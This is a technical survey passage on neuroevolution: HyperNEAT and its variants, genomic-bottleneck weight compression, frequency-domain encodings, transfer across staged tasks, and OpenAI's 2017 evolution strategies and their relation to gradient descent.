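By 2011 researchers had also used HyperNEAT to evaluate checkers positions, control teams of agents and play soccer keepaway, in which one team tries to keep the ball. Clune and colleagues report that its keepaway score was the highest any algorithm had reached. In *Critical Factors in the Performance of HyperNEAT* (2013), Thomas van den Berg and Shimon Whiteson asked how difficult HyperNEAT's benchmark tasks really were.

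They measured a task's difficulty by the size of the CPPN it requires. For several benchmarks on which HyperNEAT had done well, they looked for the fewest hidden units a CPPN needed to solve the task, and found it was never more than one. All these tasks needed only trivial regular patterns, however many connections the final networks had.

When Van den Berg and Whiteson then made the tasks harder, HyperNEAT's performance fell quickly, and it failed on every variant that required a more complex solution. This failure matters more than the finding about the benchmarks. An indirect encoding is meant to describe a large network with a short formula, so the simplicity of the successful CPPNs is not a fault in itself. But if HyperNEAT can find only the simplest formulas, its ability to build millions of connections is of limited use.

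Their explanation involves fracture, where a slight change in the situation abruptly changes the correct action. For example, a robot might have to turn left at one position, right at the next and left again after that. NEAT was already known to struggle with such problems. Van den Berg and Whiteson found that even modest fracture seemed to require quite complex CPPNs, which HyperNEAT had difficulty finding. They regard irregularity as an extreme form of fracture, and conclude that HyperNEAT's limitations are more severe than the regularity experiments suggested.

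Woolley and Stanley's attempts to evolve CPPNs towards Picbreeder images support the same conclusion, since HyperNEAT evolves CPPNs with the same kind of search. The comparison is imperfect because many different networks may solve a control task, whereas a search for the Picbreeder skull succeeds only if it produces a near-copy of that image.

HybrID answers part of the critique because it can add irregular details to a simple pattern, as the robot experiments showed. But it cannot help much if the overall pattern is complicated, because HyperNEAT has to find that pattern before the direct encoding takes over.

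### ES-HyperNEAT and the placement of neurons

In ordinary HyperNEAT, the experimenter decides how many hidden neurons to use and where to place them. Sebastian Risi and Stanley removed this requirement in 2012 with Evolvable-Substrate HyperNEAT, or ES-HyperNEAT, which works out the hidden neurons' positions from the CPPN. The experimenter still places the inputs and outputs.

For a given input neuron, the CPPN assigns a weight to every possible position of a hidden neuron, and these weights form a pattern like a picture. One neuron can represent a whole area if the weights there are uniform, but several are needed to capture the detail where the weights vary.

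The algorithm divides the available square into four quarters and computes a weight at the centre of each. If the four weights are all 0.5, their variance is zero and the division stops. If they are 1, 1, −1 and −1, their variance is 1, which is above a typical threshold of 0.5, so the algorithm divides each quarter again. It continues until the areas are uniform enough or it reaches a maximum depth. It places hidden neurons in the areas of high variance, then repeats the procedure from each hidden neuron to find connections between hidden neurons.

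This lets evolution change the number and density of neurons as well as their weights. But it is slow, because each extra level of depth can quadruple the number of positions, and the algorithm has to finish one level before it can determine which positions to examine next. Different CPPNs also produce different subdivisions, so a graphics processor (GPU), which works best when repeating the same calculation in parallel, cannot easily process a whole population together.

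*Tensor-Accelerated Eager Multi-Resolution Grids for Evolving Large-Scale Substrates* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMR-HyperNEAT. This method lists all positions at all depths in advance, evaluates the CPPN at every one in a single batch, and only then discards the positions in uniform areas. It does more calculations than ES-HyperNEAT, but a GPU can do them in parallel.

The main speed test used XOR, the problem of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. The times per generation below are for a population of 1,000 and exclude a one-time compilation delay of less than a minute.

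| Depth | Candidate positions | ES-HyperNEAT (seconds) | EMR-HyperNEAT on a GPU (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,364 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 5,460 | 46.3 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 21,844 | 200.4 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 87,380 | 2,020 | 60 |

At depth 7 the new method was 34 times as fast as the original on a GPU and 12 times as fast on an ordinary processor, so much of the gain came from the new program rather than the hardware. At depths 1 to 3 it was slower. On a set of 94,464 financial records it was 5.5 times as fast at depth 6 and had no advantage at lower depths.

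Claret and colleagues also report that EMR-HyperNEAT solved XOR more often. At depth 6 with a population of 300, it succeeded in all runs and ES-HyperNEAT in 33%, but each condition had only three runs. The new method also used a variance threshold of 0.03 instead of 0.5, which gave it more hidden neurons. Claret and colleagues argue that at equal thresholds it finds every position that ES-HyperNEAT would find, yet at the original thresholds it solved nothing. The evidence for the speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for better solutions.

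The extra speed made it practical to try networks with feedback. Networks with both feedback and connections between hidden neurons solved XOR in all ten runs, compared with two of ten for networks with neither. Other kinds of extra connection reduced the success rate on a visual task. The largest test reached depth 13, with 358 million candidate positions for neurons, although XOR needs only a handful. Each generation took nearly six hours, mostly because the program had to store the weights on disk.

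### Evolving the activation functions

HyperNEAT normally gives every neuron in the larger network the same activation function, the curve that turns a neuron's total input into its output. *Per-Node Activation Function Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026), by the same group, adds an output to the CPPN that chooses each neuron's function from a list of 18. Some are waves, such as sine, and others are monotonic (they only rise), such as the S-shaped tanh.

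Most of the experiments used parity, which asks whether an odd number of inputs is on. XOR is the version with two inputs. A single wave-shaped unit can solve parity for any number of inputs $n$. If each $x_i$ is 0 or 1, then

$$h = \cos\left(\pi\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\right)$$

is 1 when an even number of inputs is on and −1 when an odd number is, so $(1 - h)/2$ gives the answer.

Monotonic units can also solve parity, but only in combination. Let unit $h_i$ switch on when at least $i$ inputs are on, and let the output be $h_1 - h_2 + h_3 - \ldots$ up to $h_n$. With three inputs on, the output is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. With four on, it is $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 = 0$. The network needs about as many hidden units as inputs.

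Evolution found the wave solution easily but almost never found the other. When Claret and colleagues gave every neuron the sine function, all 30 runs succeeded at every size from two inputs to eight, within about four generations on average. With tanh, half the runs solved the two-input version, one in 30 solved the three-input version, and none solved anything larger. No tanh run succeeded on four inputs even when the population was raised from 50 to 2,000. The failed networks had a median of ten hidden neurons, which is more than the solution needs.

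Gradient descent gave the opposite result. On eight inputs, networks with 32 tanh units succeeded in all 30 runs, while networks with sine units never did. Claret and colleagues think that gradient descent started the sine units with small inputs, where the sine is nearly a straight line, and its small steps never moved them out of that range. Evolution avoided this problem by making larger jumps, but it could not coordinate several monotonic units.

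These parity results came from giving every neuron the same function, so they provide little evidence on whether choosing each neuron's function individually helps, and results from other tasks are mixed. On a task of separating two intertwined spirals, letting the CPPN set each neuron's function raised accuracy only from 75.2% to 76.9%. On concentric circles, this method solved the task in 67% of runs, while the uniform networks in that test never solved it. But in another test on the circles, giving every neuron the sine function succeeded in all 30 runs.

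Someone who knows that parity alternates can add a sine to the list of functions. *Bio-Inspired Palette Evolution in Indirectly Encoded Substrates* (2026), also by Claret and colleagues, tested whether evolution could find the right functions without this help. Its runs began with four monotonic functions and could add others from the same set of 18. The best strategy moved functions in and out of use on a repeating schedule, loosely modelled on the body's daily clock. It solved four-input parity in 95% of 60 runs, compared with 65% for random changes to the list. Tuning the random method raised its success rate to 83% in a separate set of runs.

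The search could only select functions that people had already written down. When Claret and colleagues also let units take the minimum or maximum of their inputs instead of the sum, nine runs solved parity without a wave function.

None of the problems in the per-neuron study had more than eight inputs. The group's earlier work with ES-HyperNEAT reached 29% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels each, and dividing the image among specialized networks raised this to 49%. Guessing would give about 10%. Both scores are far below those of backpropagation and the simple genetic algorithm in the textbook comparison.

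## The genomic bottleneck and other compressed encodings of networks

The human genome is far too small to list the connections of a human brain, so it must contain rules for making them. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. He and his colleagues imitated it by having a small neural network generate the weights of a large one, much as a CPPN does in HyperNEAT. Their results show that some capable networks have very short descriptions, but not that evolution can find them, because Zador's group used gradient descent.

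### How much wiring a genome could list

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, starts from the roughly three billion nucleotides of the human genome. Each is one of four types and so carries two bits, which makes six billion bits, or a little under a gigabyte. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, with over a thousand connections each. Picking out one neuron among $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, so a list of the targets of $10^{14}$ connections needs

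$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}.$$

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list would not even include the strengths of the connections.

A small enough brain does not have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neurons connect to which needs $302^2$ bits, or about 91,000. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, as Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

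Zador argues that the rules in larger genomes must be good enough to produce working circuits with little or no learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. He also suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because a short genome has room only for rules that work generally, not for details that matter in only one situation. He mentions the marbled lungfish, whose genome is over 40 times the size of ours, as a sign that longer genomes could have evolved. This is weak evidence, since a longer genome need not hold more information about the brain.

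The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves open how much of an adult's ability comes from the genome, because experience also shapes the connections.

### A small network that predicts the weights of a large one

Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador tested whether a short description could produce a network that performs well before any training. A small "g-network" represents the genome, and a large "p-network" represents the phenotype. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the weight between them. In the experiment on handwritten digits, each label was ten bits long. A pixel's label gave its row and column, while a hidden neuron's label was just a number.

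The training alternated between the two networks:

1. Train the p-network briefly on its task by gradient descent.
2. Train the g-network, also by gradient descent, to predict the p-network's new weights.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's predictions, and start again.

After 500 rounds, the researchers tested the p-network with only the generated weights. The results below are for the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either.

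| Task | Weights and biases in the p-network | Parameters in the g-networks | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance. The g-network had therefore captured where each weight belonged as well as the typical size of the weights.

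The method also worked on Atari games. For BeamRider, a shooting game, the p-network had 3.3 million parameters. Compressing it 492-fold preserved almost all of its trained performance, and scores stayed high up to about 3,500-fold compression.

Other work on compression makes these numbers less surprising. Shuvaev and colleagues note that researchers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. Their procedure also repeatedly pushed the p-network towards weights that the g-network could describe. They showed that some networks that classify digits well have short descriptions, but not that a typical trained network does.

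Evolving the g-network would have been much harder. In each round of the digit experiment, it learned from about 100,000 target weights for the hidden layer alone, whereas an evolutionary algorithm usually gets one score per candidate. Shuvaev and colleagues chose gradient descent for its efficiency and call natural evolution slow and inefficient by comparison. They also acknowledge that their procedure is Lamarckian, since what a p-network learns in one round goes directly into the "genome" for the next. Animals do not pass on learned connections this way.

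ES-HyperNEAT, which also evolves a small network that generates a larger one, reached at most 49% on the same digits. The two encodings differ in many ways, so the search method may not explain the whole gap. But the g-network's 94% shows that digit recognition has a short description, so the lack of one can't explain the ES-HyperNEAT result.

### Transfer to other tasks

If compression keeps only the general features of a solution, a generated network should be a good starting point for related tasks. In the first test of this idea, Shuvaev and colleagues took a network with the weights generated for digits and trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. It learned slightly more slowly than a network that started with random weights.

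Transfer from CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. A network that started with random weights needed about 20 passes through the training data, while networks that started with either generated weights or a full copy of the trained weights needed about one. The g-networks therefore preserved what was useful for the new task with about 92 times fewer parameters.

Compression helped even when the researchers transferred only the first layer. The network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when they copied that layer directly. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, probably because those layers had specialized in the original categories.

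Experiments with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, give some support to Zador's idea that a bottleneck favours general solutions. Without compression, the robots often earned high rewards by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs, whereas with compression they ran normally from the first episode. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, the robots with compression adapted faster than robots that started with a full copy of uncompressed weights. However, the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the main learning curves average just four training runs.

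On CIFAR-10 itself, the generated networks started out more accurate than ordinary networks, but they improved no faster than ordinary networks at the same level of accuracy. The g-network gave them ability before training but did not make them better learners, and Zador thinks genomes do both.

### Generating the links between modules

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to recurrent networks, which can remember earlier inputs. The network reads bits one at a time. In the parity task, it must report whether the number of ones among the last $n$ bits is odd, for every $n$ up to a maximum $N$.

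The network starts as a single module of 20 to 80 neurons that handles the last two bits. Once the network is over 98% accurate, the program adds a copy of the module to handle three bits, and so on. Each copy keeps the original's internal weights, but the links from one module to the next have to be learned. Hamidi and colleagues trained these links either directly or through a g-network, which received the number of the module and the numbers of the two neurons being linked.

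With modules of $M$ neurons, direct training has to adjust about $NM^2$ weights, so each new link between 80-neuron modules adds 6,400 weights. The g-network's size hardly changed as $N$ grew, and both methods reached $N = 40$. Networks with generated links also tolerated random changes to those links better when their modules were small.

The g-network used nearly the same pattern of links throughout. The correlation between the links of different modules averaged 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. Parity suits this repetition because every module can do the same job of combining one more bit with the result so far. But the savings also appeared on a second task, in which the network had to compare the latest bit with one from $n$ steps earlier.

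This study also used backpropagation for all training. Some g-networks made no progress for a while, depending on their random starting weights. Direct training was much less sensitive to the starting weights. Hamidi and colleagues leave evolving the g-network to future work. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023), another study of the genomic bottleneck, observes that neuroevolution had not yet reproduced nature's systematic discovery of powerful architectures.

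### Evolving frequency coefficients

Researchers in Switzerland had already evolved a compressed description of a different kind. Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012), in *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, borrowed the mathematics of JPEG image compression, which represents a picture as a sum of waves and discards the finest ones. Their genotype is a short list of wave strengths, or coefficients. In a row of $N$ weights, the coefficients $c_0, c_1, \ldots$ determine the weight at position $j$, counting from 1:

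$$w_j = \frac{c_0 + 2\left(c_1\cos\theta_j + c_2\cos 2\theta_j + \ldots + c_{N-1}\cos (N-1)\theta_j\right)}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{(2j-1)\pi}{2N}.$$

Suppose $N = 4$, $c_0 = 2$, $c_1 = 1$ and the other coefficients are zero. The four weights are then 1.92, 1.38, 0.62 and 0.08, a smooth slope. The same two coefficients would produce a smooth slope of a thousand weights. Adding coefficients allows finer detail, and with all $N$ of them the formula can produce any row of weights. A small change to a coefficient always causes a small change in the weights.

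Koutník and colleagues tested the encoding on a simulated octopus arm with ten segments, each with three muscles. A network with 3,680 weights had to move the arm so that its tip touched a target. They searched for the encoding's coefficients with an evolution strategy that keeps an average and a spread for each coefficient, samples candidates from them, and adjusts both according to the candidates' scores.

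When evolution searched over 20 coefficients instead of the separate weights, it reached a fitness of 0.75 out of 1 over 11 times faster, in 455 evaluations on average. Ten coefficients were too few and did worse than evolving the weights directly. The 20-coefficient controllers were also the best at reaching the target from new starting positions.

This success depended on how people had arranged the weights. The arrangement that worked with 20 coefficients had four dimensions, which reflected the segments and muscles of the arm. With a two-dimensional arrangement of the same weights, even 80 coefficients did not reach an average of 0.75. On a smaller network of 728 weights, a three-dimensional arrangement removed the encoding's advantage. As with HyperNEAT, people had built knowledge into the layout that evolution did not have to discover.

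The largest of these evolved networks drove a car in TORCS, a racing game. In *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Koutník, Cuccu and colleagues evolved frequency coefficients for networks with over a million weights. The networks steered the car around a track using video from the driver's viewpoint. The companion paper, *Evolving Large-Scale Neural Networks for Vision-Based TORCS* (2013), explains that TORCS controllers usually received a small set of measurements chosen for the task. Koutník and colleagues thought direct encoding was infeasible for networks with tens of thousands of weights, but in 2017 Uber's genetic algorithm evolved four million weights without a smooth encoding.

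The driving was less complicated than one might infer from the use of a million weights. *Evolving deep unsupervised convolutional networks for vision-based reinforcement learning* describes a later system that first reduced each image to a few features. Evolution could then solve the task with extremely small controllers, which suggests that the earlier networks were so large mainly because they received whole images.

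### Learning a series of tasks

An encoding that helps evolution find one solution may not help it build on that solution. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues tested this in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (2025), using tasks that became harder in stages. They use "transfer" to mean using what was learned at one stage to master the next, whereas Shuvaev and colleagues tested transfer by giving a network a new set of pictures.

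Two of the tasks involved logic circuits. In the parity task, each level added an input bit. In Simple ALU, each of nine levels added an operation, such as AND or a shift, and the network had to keep performing all the earlier ones. Candidates moved up only after solving the current level perfectly.

The other group of tasks involved simulated robots. In one, a robot had to pass seven invisible markers in a maze in the correct order. In another, a running robot faced higher and higher obstacles.

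Nisioti and colleagues compared NEAT, CMA-ES, HyperNEAT and PPO, with ten trials for each condition.

| Task | CMA-ES | NEAT | HyperNEAT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | All levels | All levels | Fell off after early progress | First level |
| Simple ALU | All nine levels | Stopped at level 5 | Fell off after early progress | First level |
| Maze with seven markers | About 3 | About 5 | About 3 | 1 |

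PPO solved six-bit parity when it started on that problem, so its difficulty lay in moving between levels. Telling PPO where the next marker was did not help it in the maze. MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate for each of many kinds of behaviour, explored the whole maze but scored badly because it did not pass the markers in order. NEAT did best on the obstacles too, but when controlling a four-legged robot in the maze, it reached only the first marker.

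HyperNEAT did better on a deceptive maze, where heading straight for the goal leads into a wall. It got around the wall, while PPO stayed there. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to the large jumps that indirect encodings can make. But HyperNEAT succeeded only in a simplified maze with a simple robot. It failed with the four-legged robot and in a larger maze with several traps.

They conclude that indirect encodings avoid local optima more easily but fail to transfer skills. HyperNEAT was the only indirect encoding they tested, so the conclusion may not hold for others. HyperNEAT also did about as well as CMA-ES in the maze with markers, so the evidence that it fails to transfer skills is much clearer for the circuits than for the robots.

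### Why a short genotype can be hard to evolve

Nisioti and colleagues also warn that indirect encodings can make the search landscape chaotic or degenerate. In a chaotic landscape, a small mutation can change fitness drastically and unpredictably, so offspring often lose what made their parents successful. In a degenerate one, many different genotypes give much the same result, so selection has few differences in fitness to act on. Searching over 20 numbers in such a landscape may be harder than searching over thousands of weights that each have a small, steady effect.

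Koutník and colleagues point out that in HyperNEAT, adjusting a weight of the CPPN changes the larger network gradually, but adding a unit or connection to the CPPN can abruptly change weights throughout that network. Such jumps could help a population escape a dead end, but they could also disrupt skills it has already acquired. The frequency encoding avoids these jumps because its formula stays fixed and only the coefficients vary.

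Other indirect encodings may transfer better than HyperNEAT. In *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, Stuy and Weddington (2026) evolved networks from L-systems, which are sets of rules for repeatedly rewriting a string of symbols. With the rules "replace a with ab" and "replace b with a", the string a grows into ab, then aba, then abaab. The networks controlled simulated creatures that searched for food, and the networks' connections could change during a creature's lifetime.

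After 1,000 generations, the best creatures collected an average of 3,802 pieces of food over eight runs, compared with 1,388 for a direct encoding. When Stuy and Weddington moved the populations to an unfamiliar maze, the averages were 2,455 and 422. Starting the direct encoding with networks that L-systems had generated did not remove the difference, so most of the benefit came from mutating and recombining the rules. But half of the directly encoded populations never became competitive even in the original world. The maze also required the same skill, finding food, so the creatures did not have to add new skills while keeping old ones, which HyperNEAT failed to do on the logic circuits.

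## OpenAI's 2017 experiments with evolution strategies

Researchers developed compressed encodings partly because they doubted that evolution could search over every weight of a large network separately. In March 2017 OpenAI published experiments that did this with a direct encoding, on networks with up to about a million weights, and roughly equalled some of the leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) used a simple evolution strategy (ES), a type of method that Rechenberg and Schwefel developed in the 1970s. The program keeps one central set of weights, tests many random perturbations of it, and moves the centre towards those that scored well. Unlike CMA-ES, it does not track how pairs of weights vary together, so its memory use stays manageable.

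### The smoothed objective

Let $\theta$ be the list of a network's weights and $F(\theta)$ the total reward the network earns in an episode. Backpropagation cannot differentiate $F$, because the reward comes from a game or simulator whose inner workings the training program cannot access. $F$ may also change abruptly. For example, a small change to the weights may leave every action the same, while a slightly larger one makes the agent jump a moment earlier and survive.

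ES deals with both problems by maximizing the average score of a cloud of nearby networks:

$$\eta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim N(0, I)}\,F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ contains one random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the perturbation. Suppose a network has a single weight and scores 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. The score is flat on both sides, so its slope doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight. But in this example $\eta$ is the share of perturbed weights that land above the threshold, which rises steadily as the unperturbed weight increases. It is 0.16 when the unperturbed weight is one $\sigma$ below the threshold, 0.5 at the threshold and 0.84 one $\sigma$ above.

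To find the gradient of $\eta$, write $z = \theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ for a perturbed set of weights and $p_\theta(z)$ for its probability density. Then $\eta(\theta) = \int F(z)\,p_\theta(z)\,dz$. Moving the centre $\theta$ changes how likely each $z$ is, but not its score $F(z)$, so only the density needs differentiating. For a normal distribution, $\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(z) = p_\theta(z)\,(z - \theta)/\sigma^2$, and $(z - \theta)/\sigma^2$ equals $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Therefore

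$$\nabla\eta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right].$$

The program estimates this average from $n$ perturbations and takes a step of size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

### Mirrored pairs and ranks

Salimans and colleagues tested every perturbation together with its opposite. A mirrored pair gives the estimate

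$$\frac{F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon) - F(\theta - \sigma\varepsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose there are two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the score is $F = -(a-3)^2 - (b+1)^2$, which is highest at $a = 3$, $b = -1$. The search starts at $(0, 0)$ with $\sigma = 1$ and happens to draw the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$.

| Direction | Score in that direction | Score in the opposite direction | Estimate |
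|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −8 | −16 | (4, 4) |
| (1, −1) | −4 | −20 | (8, −8) |

The mean of the two estimates is $(6, -2)$, which is the exact gradient. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weights move to $(0.6, -0.2)$ and the score rises from −10 to −6.4. The first pair alone would have moved $b$ the wrong way. The mean is exact here because the function is quadratic and the two directions are perpendicular and equally long. With random directions and a real task, the estimate is very noisy.

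Without the opposite perturbations, the same two directions would give $(-8, -8)$ and $(-4, 4)$, with a mean of $(-6, -2)$, which moves $a$ away from its best value. All the scores are negative, so the formula moves the parameters away from every perturbation, even the better ones. Errors like this would cancel out over enough random samples, but mirrored pairs remove this one immediately because subtracting one score in a pair from the other removes any constant added to all the scores.

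Salimans and colleagues also replaced the scores with their ranks, so that one extreme score could not dominate an update. If the four scores in the example become evenly spaced values from −0.5 for the worst to 0.5 for the best, the estimate is about $(0.33, -0.17)$. It would be the same if the worst score were −2,000 instead of −20. Using ranks makes the estimate somewhat less accurate, since its components have a ratio of 2 to −1, while those of the true gradient have a ratio of 3 to −1.

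### Sharing random seeds

Standard reinforcement learning methods can also run on many machines, but the machines usually have to exchange whole gradients, which for a network with a million weights means a million numbers each time. An ES worker only has to send the score of its episode. The other workers have its random seed, so they can regenerate the perturbation that produced the score. Each worker then computes the same new weights.

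Each worker stored a large block of random numbers and took its perturbations from randomly chosen places in the block. This part took little time even with 1,440 workers. Workers also did not need backpropagation or a value function, a second network that many reinforcement learning methods train to predict future reward. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving these out reduced the computation per episode by about two thirds.

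Some workers still had to wait because episodes vary in length, so Salimans and colleagues cut long episodes short. A limit of twice the average length, for example, keeps the processors busy at least half the time. Allen, Raisbeck and Lee (2022) object in *A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this biases the estimate, because it discards some information from long episodes. The bias could be serious in tasks where the reward depends on how long the agent survives.

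Salimans and colleagues report how many processors they used but not how many perturbations went into each update. Two later studies from Uber AI Labs, both discussed below, give the number as 10,000. One takes it from the code released with the OpenAI paper, and the other from the settings of the humanoid experiment.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

Reinforcement learning also has to try out variations. Policy gradient methods, a large family that includes PPO, usually do this by choosing actions partly at random at every step. They then make the actions of successful episodes more likely. For an episode with $T$ steps, actions $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ and total reward $R$, the simplest estimate of the gradient is

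$$R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p(a_t),$$

while the corresponding estimate in ES is $R\,\varepsilon/\sigma$.

The policy gradient contains a separate random term for each step. If no single action has much effect on the total reward, these terms are nearly independent, and the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps, $T$. An estimate from a 1,000-step episode then has ten times the variance of one from a 100-step episode, and averaging out the noise takes about ten times as many episodes. ES makes only one random draw per episode, before the first step, so a longer episode adds no further noise of this kind.

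Salimans and colleagues tested this on the game Pong by having the agent choose an action every one, two, three or four frames. Choosing more often gives each episode more steps. ES took around 100 updates to learn the game at each setting.

Policy gradient methods can reduce the problem by discounting distant rewards or using a value function, although both can bias the estimate if an action has effects much later. They can also use the timing of rewards within an episode, which ES ignores.

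The comparison also depends on the number of weights. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which random actions explore a space of 6,000 dimensions, while random weights explore only 17. A network with a million weights would reverse that advantage if all its dimensions mattered, but Salimans and colleagues argue that often not all of them do. For example, if a model receives every input twice, it has twice as many weights but the problem is no harder. On Atari, the larger of the two networks they tried did slightly better on average.

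### Results on simulated robots and Atari games

In the humanoid task, one of the hardest standard robot tasks of the time, a network had to make a simulated human figure walk in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. With 1,440 processor cores on 80 machines, ES reached the target score of 6,000 in a median of 10 minutes over seven runs. On a single 18-core machine it needed about 11 hours. The cluster used slightly more processor time in total, so it saved waiting time but not computation. The blog post that accompanied the paper, OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), reports a time of about 10 hours on 32 cores for A3C, a reinforcement learning method in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and update a shared network.

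On six simpler control tasks, Salimans and colleagues compared ES with TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. Both methods trained the same small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units. ES reached TRPO's final score on all six tasks. To do so, it needed 0.3 times as many simulator steps as TRPO on a swimming robot and 0.6 times as many on HalfCheetah, but about seven times as many on a hopping robot and eight times as many on a two-legged walker.

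ES also trained networks to play 51 Atari games from raw pixels, taking about an hour per game on 720 cores. It scored higher than A3C's published one-day results on 23 games and lower on 28. The table shows some of the larger differences, along with the scores from the 2014 HyperNEAT study.

| Game | ES, one hour | A3C, one day | HyperNEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 11,200 | 106 | 800 |
| Venture | 760 | 19 | 0 |
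| Atlantis | 1,267,410 | 772,392 | 61,260 |
| Beam Rider | 744 | 13,236 | 1,413 |
| Breakout | 9.5 | 552 | 2.8 |
| Q*bert | 148 | 13,752 | 695 |

Salimans and colleagues estimate that ES needed between 3 and 10 times as much data as A3C to match its final performance on most games. In the main comparison, ES used a billion frames of each game and A3C used 320 million, but the two did about the same amount of neural network computation. The extra data is easy to generate in a fast simulator, but needing it would be a serious drawback for a physical robot.

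### Virtual batch normalization

These results depended on a change to the network. ES learns only if some perturbations do better than others, so the perturbed networks have to behave differently from one another. Salimans and colleagues found that in some games, perturbed versions of DeepMind's standard Atari network tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen.

OpenAI's researchers used virtual batch normalization to make the agent's actions more sensitive to small differences in the network's activity. Before training, the program sets aside a fixed sample of game screens. It then rescales each unit's activity using the average and spread of that unit's activity on those screens. If a unit's activity is always between 99 and 101, for example, rescaling turns these small differences into large ones that can change the agent's action. With this normalization, evolution strategies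 matched policy gradient methods on most games. For the hopping and swimming robots, the researchers instead restricted each part of an action to ten possible values, so that small changes in the weights could produce abrupt changes in movement.

Other methods could use the same normalization, so Pagliuca and colleagues ask in *Efficacy of Modern Evolutionary Strategies* how much of ES's advantage over related evolutionary methods came from the normalization rather than from ES itself.

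Exploring through weights also produces different behaviour from exploring through actions. ES found humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, which Salimans and colleagues never saw with TRPO, although these gaits scored between 70% and 100% of the best result. But ES scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to collect a key on the first level. OpenAI found that a random network is very unlikely to get the key, while random actions occasionally succeed.

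### Evolution or gradient descent

OpenAI warned in its blog post that ES "has very little to do with biological evolution". The perturbed networks never have offspring of their own. After each round, the program merges all of them, including the worst, into one update of the central weights, so there are no separate lineages to explore different solutions at the same time.

The update closely resembles the method of finite differences, which estimates a slope by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that the two estimates approach each other under certain conditions.

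In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) compared ES directly with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on the handwritten digits of MNIST. SGD is the version of gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples for each step. Backpropagation can compute the true gradient on this task, so they could measure the error in the ES estimate. Their network had 3,274,634 weights, and they used 10,000 perturbations per update with $\sigma = 0.002$.

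The correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient was only 3.9%. Yet after 2,000 updates the network classified 96.99% of the test digits correctly, compared with 98.69% for SGD.

Such a low correlation is what geometry predicts. In a space with $d$ dimensions, $k$ random directions cover only a small part of the gradient if $k$ is much smaller than $d$, and the correlation is roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$. If the 10,000 perturbations came in mirrored pairs, there were 5,000 separate directions, which gives

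$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000}{3{,}274{,}634}} \approx 0.039.$$

ES can still learn because the errors are random. Over many updates they largely cancel, while the small correct part keeps pointing uphill.

Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to the true gradient until the result correlated with the true gradient only as well as the ES estimate did. The accuracy of this noisy SGD followed that of ES almost exactly throughout training, including most of the small fluctuations. They used it as a fast substitute for ES and found that a correlation of about 20% should be enough to match ordinary SGD. Reaching 20% took about 274,000 perturbations. Since the correlation grows with the square root of the number of perturbations, increasing it fivefold takes more than 25 times as many.

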